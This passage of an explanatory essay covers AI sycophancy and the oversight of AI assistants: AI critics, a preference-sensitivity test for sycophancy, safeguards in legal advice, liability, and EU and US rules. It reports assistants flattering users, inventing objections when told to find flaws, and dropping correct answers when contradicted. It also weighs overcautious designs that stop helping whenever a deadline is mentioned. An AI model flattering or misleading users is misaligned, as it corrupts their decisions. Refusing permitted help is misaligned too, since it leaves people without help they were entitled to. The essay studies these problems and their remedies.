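A less hostile procedure may work as well or better. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers who disagree work together to reduce their dispute to simple points that the judge can check. This improved judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average and by as much as 27.5% in some conditions. The useful part of a debate may be finding exactly where two answers differ, which the advisers can do without competing.

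### People who are asked to disagree

Organizations often ask someone to argue against a plan before they adopt it. This role is called devil's advocate, after the Catholic official who used to argue against making a candidate a saint.

*Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth of the University of California, Berkeley, and two colleagues, tested whether assigned disagreement works as well as sincere disagreement. It compared three versions of a devil's advocate with a person who appeared to disagree sincerely. Groups produced more original ideas with the sincere dissenter than with any of the devil's advocates.

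A related experiment, *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* (2001), suggests why. People who heard a sincere dissenter thought about both sides of the question, while those who heard a devil's advocate tended to come up with more arguments for what they already believed. A sincere dissenter risks unpopularity, which gives others a reason to take her seriously. A group that has listened to a devil's advocate may feel that it has considered the other side when it has only heard someone play a role.

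Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found a similar difference in *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002), an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups that agreed from the start mostly looked for information that supported their choice. Including a member who really preferred another option reduced this bias more than appointing a devil's advocate did.

Role-playing is still better than nothing in some settings. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review combined earlier experiments and found that people made better decisions when a devil's advocate criticized an expert's recommendation than when they got only the recommendation. Nemeth's experiments also measured how people thought rather than how many errors they caught, and a devil's advocate who spots a false date is useful whether or not anyone believes she is sincere.

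### Opponents with nothing to lose

An AI critic is also a devil's advocate, since it attacks a plan because someone told it to. But unlike the advocates in the economists' models, it needs no reward to search for evidence. It can also read a whole contract in seconds and look for problems on every page.

An AI critic's lack of a stake matters more for which objections it raises and what it does with them. A lawyer who makes ten weak objections loses credibility with the judge, so she has a reason to choose carefully, while an AI critic loses nothing by objecting to a sound letter. A real opponent can also persist, as the lawyers in *Flycatcher* did when they took their complaint to the judge, but an AI critic usually has no one to tell except the user.

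Yule Guttenbeil, an Australian lawyer, regularly asks AI assistants to attack his own documents. In *Hallucinated scepticism* (2026), he writes that the assistants usually invent weaknesses. Many of their criticisms concern points the document already addresses, and sometimes the assistant has just praised the same point as a strength. When he objects, the assistant admits that the criticism was empty.

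On this account, an assistant invents objections to comply with a request for flaws, just as it might offer praise to a user who wanted reassurance. Invented objections are harder to detect than fabricated citations, because checking whether a weakness is real takes knowledge of the subject.

Guttenbeil is only one person, judging criticism of his own work. He reports that assistants become more accurate after three to five rounds of pushback. They may have started reading more carefully, or they may have dropped valid objections along with the invented ones, as Jittham's models dropped correct answers. Hamroun's test provides stronger evidence. In it, AI peer reviewers usually rejected or demanded major changes to papers that leading journals had already published.

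The critics in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues more often made the opposite mistake, approving wrong solutions. They were free to agree with the solution, whereas Guttenbeil asks his assistants to attack. He now tells them they may answer that they found no weakness, and he makes them quote the passage they are criticizing. He says this helps but does not fully solve the problem.

A hypothetical example shows why a critic's freedom to approve matters to someone who cannot judge the objections himself. Suppose half of all landlords' letters contain a serious flaw. A critic told to attack reports a serious flaw in 95% of the flawed letters and 85% of the sound ones, so its objection raises the chance that a letter is flawed from 50% to only 53%. A critic free to approve reports a serious flaw in 70% of the flawed letters and 15% of the sound ones. Its objection raises the chance to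 82%, and its approval lowers it to 26%. The second critic misses more flaws, but the landlord learns much more from its answer.

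## Deploying assistants where no one opposes the user

An organization that gives its staff or customers an AI assistant cannot supply an opponent for every conversation, but it can work out in advance which mistakes nobody is likely to notice and add a check for those. Regulators can do the same when they decide which uses of AI need outside scrutiny.

### Four questions about a use

Four questions show where a check is missing:

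- Who suffers if the answer is wrong?
- Do those people see the answer?
- Can they reply before anyone acts on it?
- Can someone settle the point by looking it up?

The following three uses of an assistant are hypothetical. A caseworker tells an assistant she suspects that a man applying for disability benefit is exaggerating, and asks it to assess his file. The assistant agrees with her, and she refuses the claim. A doctor asks for a treatment plan for the diagnosis he already favours. The founder of a café asks for a review of her plan to open four more and mentions that she has fallen in love with the first site.

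| | Benefits refusal | Treatment advice | Founder's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffers | The claimant | The patient | The founder, her investors and her staff |
| What they see | The refusal letter | The prescription | The founder sees everything, investors see the plan, staff may see nothing |
| Can they reply in time? | Usually only on appeal | Yes, but few know enough | Investors can, before they pay |
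| What someone can look up | Dates and income, but not whether he is exaggerating | Doses and interactions, but often not the diagnosis | Rents and prices, but not future sales |

The claimant would make a good opponent, since he wants the money and knows his own condition. He mainly needs an early chance to reply. The patient has just as much at stake but cannot judge the diagnosis, so a second doctor would help her more than a right to object. An investor may question the founder's sales forecast because his own money is at risk. If the founder uses her savings instead, she has the most to lose, but she is also the one who liked the assistant's answer. A patient who consults a chatbot on her own is in the same position.

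The answers also depend on whether the error favors the claimant. If the caseworker likes the claimant and the assistant helps the caseworker approve a weak claim, taxpayers lose money but never see the decision.

### Letting the affected person reply

One proposal is to tell people when AI contributed to a decision about them and let them contest it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls for a "credible second look", with plain notice, an easy way to appeal, and a prompt, impartial review. A company's appeal unit should be separate from the people who made the decision, and the person affected should be able to take the case to an outside body such as an ombudsman.

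The claimant cannot see the caseworker's conversation with the assistant, so it matters how much he has to prove. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision. A medical report that the refusal letter does not address might be enough to trigger a review, even if the claimant does not know what the assistant wrote.

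Appeals are a limited check because most people don't make them. In American Medicare Advantage plans, most appeals succeeded at least in part, but they changed only about 10% of all refusals. An appeal may also come too late. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that people on welfare must get a hearing before the state stops their payments, but in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) it allowed the government to stop disability benefits first and hold the hearing afterwards.

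Explaining a decision doesn't always help someone challenge it. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) separates people who accept a decision as correct and want to change the outcome from people who think the decision is wrong. An agency that tells a claimant he would have qualified with $500 less in savings helps him if he is in the first group. A claimant who thinks the agency made a mistake needs to know what savings it recorded and where it got that figure.

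### Independent reviewers and published error rates

Outsiders could also review an assistant's work. The Gujarat experiment suggests that it matters who assigns and pays the reviewers, so a national audit office, not the benefits agency, should choose them and the files. They would need to see the whole conversation, because an assessment can look reasonable to someone who doesn't know that the caseworker asked for it.

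Independence removes a reason to approve bad work, but a reviewer on a fixed fee still has no financial reason to look for it, because a quick look earns the same as a careful one. Paying for accuracy, as Gujarat did, is harder here because two careful people may honestly disagree about whether a claimant is exaggerating.

Reviewing every decision is also expensive. If each review costs $25, checking 100,000 decisions costs $2.5 million, while checking a random sample of 400 costs $10,000. If reviewers find errors in 5% of the sample, the error rate across all decisions is probably between 3% and 7%. The public learns roughly how often the agency is wrong, but the reviewers have corrected only 20 of about 5,000 wrong decisions. The same trade-off applies to Utah's acne pilot when it moves from checking every prescription to checking a sample.

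Publishing the error rate gives an agency a reason to improve, but also a reason to define errors narrowly. The FBI and the Justice Department, for example, judged nearly all the errors in their own surveillance applications to be immaterial. The outside reviewers should therefore decide what counts as an error. Careless reviewers can also make an agency look better than it is, since reviewers who catch only 60% of errors will report a true rate of 5% as 3%. Adding files with known errors to the sample would show how many errors the reviewers miss.

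### Testing whether the user's wishes change the answer

The test proposed by Stanford Law School can detect sycophancy even when nobody knows the right answer. The tester first changes only the user's apparent wish, then changes a fact that should matter. In a case like Dela Torre's, one user would hint that she hopes her lawyer's letter is wrong, and another would give no hint. The tester would compare the assistant's conclusions, confidence, cited authorities, treatment of unfavourable law and recommended actions.

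The tester would then tell the assistant that the client never signed the release. This should change the answer a great deal, so an assistant that repeats its earlier advice fails. A refusal also counts as an answer, so an assistant cannot pass by declining every question.

One pair of answers is not enough to show that a hint changed the advice, because an assistant's answers vary by chance. If the assistant advises reopening the settlement in 10% of trials without the hint, two such trials would disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). But if it gives that advice in 10 of 100 trials without the hint and 35 of 100 with it, chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

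Another reason Stanford Law School recommends testing assistants with repeated trials and whole conversations is that an assistant can pass on one question and still drift toward the user's view as the exchange lengthens. Choosing a model that reasons before it answers does not replace this testing. In Jittham's tests, reasoning models abandoned a correct answer in 17.3% of trials when a user contradicted them, compared with 21.5% for other models, a difference that could be due to chance.

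A benefits agency could run the same test on its own files by deleting the caseworker's opinion and asking the assistant again. If the assistant recommends refusal in 40% of files with her opinion and 30% without it, her opinion changed the recommendation in at least one file in ten. The agency could publish that figure alongside its error rate. A second model could read the files without her opinion, though it may make the same mistakes as the first.

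An assistant that is wrong regardless of what the user wants will still pass this test. The test is also harder to run if the caseworker's remark contains evidence, for instance that she saw the claimant carrying heavy boxes. The tester then has to delete her opinion but keep what she saw, and people often write both in one sentence.

### When an assistant should slow down or stop

A stricter proposal would bar assistants from reaching conclusions about a user's own case. Stanford Law School describes four stages in a legal conversation: the assistant explains the law in light of the user's facts, says how it applies to her, shifts that assessment toward what she wants, and recommends a step or drafts a document. Sycophancy enters at the third stage, which an assistant would never reach if it did not apply the law to anyone's case.

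But it would also refuse to tell a tenant whether her eviction notice looks valid. Stanford Law School therefore proposes a safeguard with two triggers. One applies when the assistant is about to make a personal recommendation or draft something for the user to file or sign. The assistant then asks for missing facts, separates the user's claims from what the documents show, raises the arguments against her, and says how confident it is.

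The other trigger is the user mentioning a deadline, possible criminal charges, a final judgment against her or a lawyer she already has. The assistant then stops and refers her to a licensed lawyer. Dela Torre would have set off both triggers, because she wanted a motion drafted, and she had a lawyer and a closed case.

The questions in the first trigger are especially useful to people without lawyers. Lou and Shin point out that experts select and organize the facts in legal benchmarks, while self-represented litigants often bury the important facts or leave them out. A model may not ask for those facts unprompted. Lou and Shin cite research in which training models to reason better made them 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer when they lacked the necessary information.

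The second trigger is harder to defend, because nearly every lawsuit has deadlines. Lou and Shin report that about three-quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed each year in American state courts involve someone without a lawyer. In 2013, 98% of tenants in New York eviction cases had no lawyer. A tenant with five days to respond would be sent to a lawyer she cannot afford when she most needs help.

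Suppose 1,000 tenants without lawyers use an assistant. It helps 300 of them raise a valid defence worth $2,000 each and misleads 50 into losing $5,000 each, for a net gain of $350,000. An assistant that stops helping at the first mention of a deadline prevents the losses but also gives up the gains. If the assistant asks questions instead, and this halves the number misled but deters a tenth of those it would have helped, the net gain rises to $415,000. These figures leave out what landlords spend answering hopeless arguments, a kind of cost Nippon has also faced.

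A fairer rule would depend on whether the user has anyone else to ask. Dela Torre had a lawyer and might have found another. A tenant with no lawyer should still get the deadline, the right form, the arguments on both sides and the number of a free legal clinic.

### Making developers pay for bad advice

Liability would give injured people, and lawyers who take a share of the damages, a reason to look for errors. Stanford Law School argues that Nippon's lawsuit should be treated as a product liability case, because OpenAI released a system whose design did nothing to prevent it from giving tailored legal conclusions. Such claims may work best when the injured person is not the user, as with Nippon, which had no reason to like what ChatGPT told Dela Torre.

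However, few injured people sue, as the New York study of negligent hospital care found. Suppose an assistant's errors cost people $10 million a year and they recover 2% of that, or $200,000, from the developer. A fix that costs $1 million and prevents half the errors would save the public $5 million but the developer only $100,000, so the threat of lawsuits would not give the developer a financial reason to make it. Users flattered by an assistant may sue even less often, because many will never conclude that its advice was bad. Much larger awards could make the fix worthwhile for the developer, but they could also lead developers to stop their assistants from answering legal and medical questions.

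Court orders have a different weakness, because they can require rules that judges are not well placed to write. Nippon wants a judge to bar OpenAI from practising law in Illinois. Stanford Law School notes that OpenAI could obey only by redesigning ChatGPT, so the court would have to specify which answers ChatGPT must refuse and how to measure compliance.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, applies its main duties to uses it classes as high-risk. These uses include deciding who qualifies for public benefits and some uses in medical devices. A general assistant's comments on a founder's plan are not among them.

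In July 2026 lawmakers postponed these duties. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those that control access to essential services, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Medical devices are in the later group, according to the National Law Review (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations in member countries. Under the amended text in *AI Act Documents*, public authorities, such as benefits agencies, have until August 2, 2030 to bring older systems into line, unless they change the design significantly before then.

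The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override it and "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much. That warning fits a caseworker who accepts whatever the AI recommends better than it fits sycophancy, because a caseworker who formed her opinion first may not feel that she is relying on the AI when it agrees with her.

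Article 26 of the Act requires organizations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but leaves them free to organize their own staff, so the caseworker's supervisor could do it. Neither article requires the overseer to work for another organization or have a reason to disagree. The strictest rule covers systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work, but both can work for the same organization and want the same result.

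The Act does more to help people who already have a motive to challenge a decision. The European Commission's *Article 86* entitles people whom a high-risk system has seriously affected to an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, but not to a new decision. It doesn't cover systems that count as high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. BEUC (2026), which represents European consumer groups, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* that these explanations must be good enough for people to challenge the decision.

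The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, lets people contest important decisions that rest solely on automated processing and ask for a human to step in. But the rule may not apply when a caseworker makes the final decision herself. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* adds that such decisions are harder to contest, because the claimant has to work out how she used the AI's advice.

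Outside bodies can also act as opponents. Anyone who suspects a breach of the AI Act can complain to the regulator under Article 85 (reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*), though a wrong decision is not necessarily a breach. Agencies that enforce discrimination law can obtain a system's documentation through the regulator. They have a reason to look for unfair treatment, but not for an assistant that agrees too readily with all caseworkers alike.

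### The American proposal on undisclosed steering

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive business practices. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), proposed in July, would apply that ban to companies that steer an AI's answers toward goals their customers don't know about. The announcement by the FTC (2026) focuses on "undisclosed ideological objectives" and on state laws, such as Colorado's, that it believes push companies to alter answers.

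The proposal does not mention sycophancy, but Stanford Law School infers that it applies, reasoning that a company that trains an assistant to keep people talking is pursuing a goal that users like Dela Torre never asked for. The FTC would still have to prove that the company misled consumers, judged by what a reasonable person would expect, and that the deception mattered to them.

Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, argues that slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" are ordinary advertising exaggeration, and that the FTC needs surveys or similar evidence of what customers take them to promise. He adds that a question about a marriage has no single best answer, so nobody can show that the assistant departed from it. The preference-sensitivity test partly avoids this second problem because it shows that an answer changed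 with the user's wishes without identifying the best one. If a company advertised its assistant as immune to flattery, the FTC could test that claim.

The proposal also treats errors caused by technical limits differently from errors caused by design, as Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains. It generally exempts hallucinations because they result from technical limits, and a developer could claim the same exemption for sycophancy. Yang and colleagues' finding that models were already sycophantic before preference training would support that claim. But OpenAI's decision to reward GPT-4o for thumbs-up clicks looks more like a design choice. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), writing with 20 other attorneys general to oppose the proposal, warns that even hallucinations may become a design choice as developers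 learn to prevent them.

Even if the FTC adopted the proposal and applied it to sycophancy, companies would not need to have anyone review an assistant's answers, let alone someone with a reason to disagree. A company could avoid a charge of deception by prominently telling users that its assistant tends to take their side. That warning might not protect users much, since labelling advice as coming from an AI did not weaken its influence in the *Science* study of personal quarrels.
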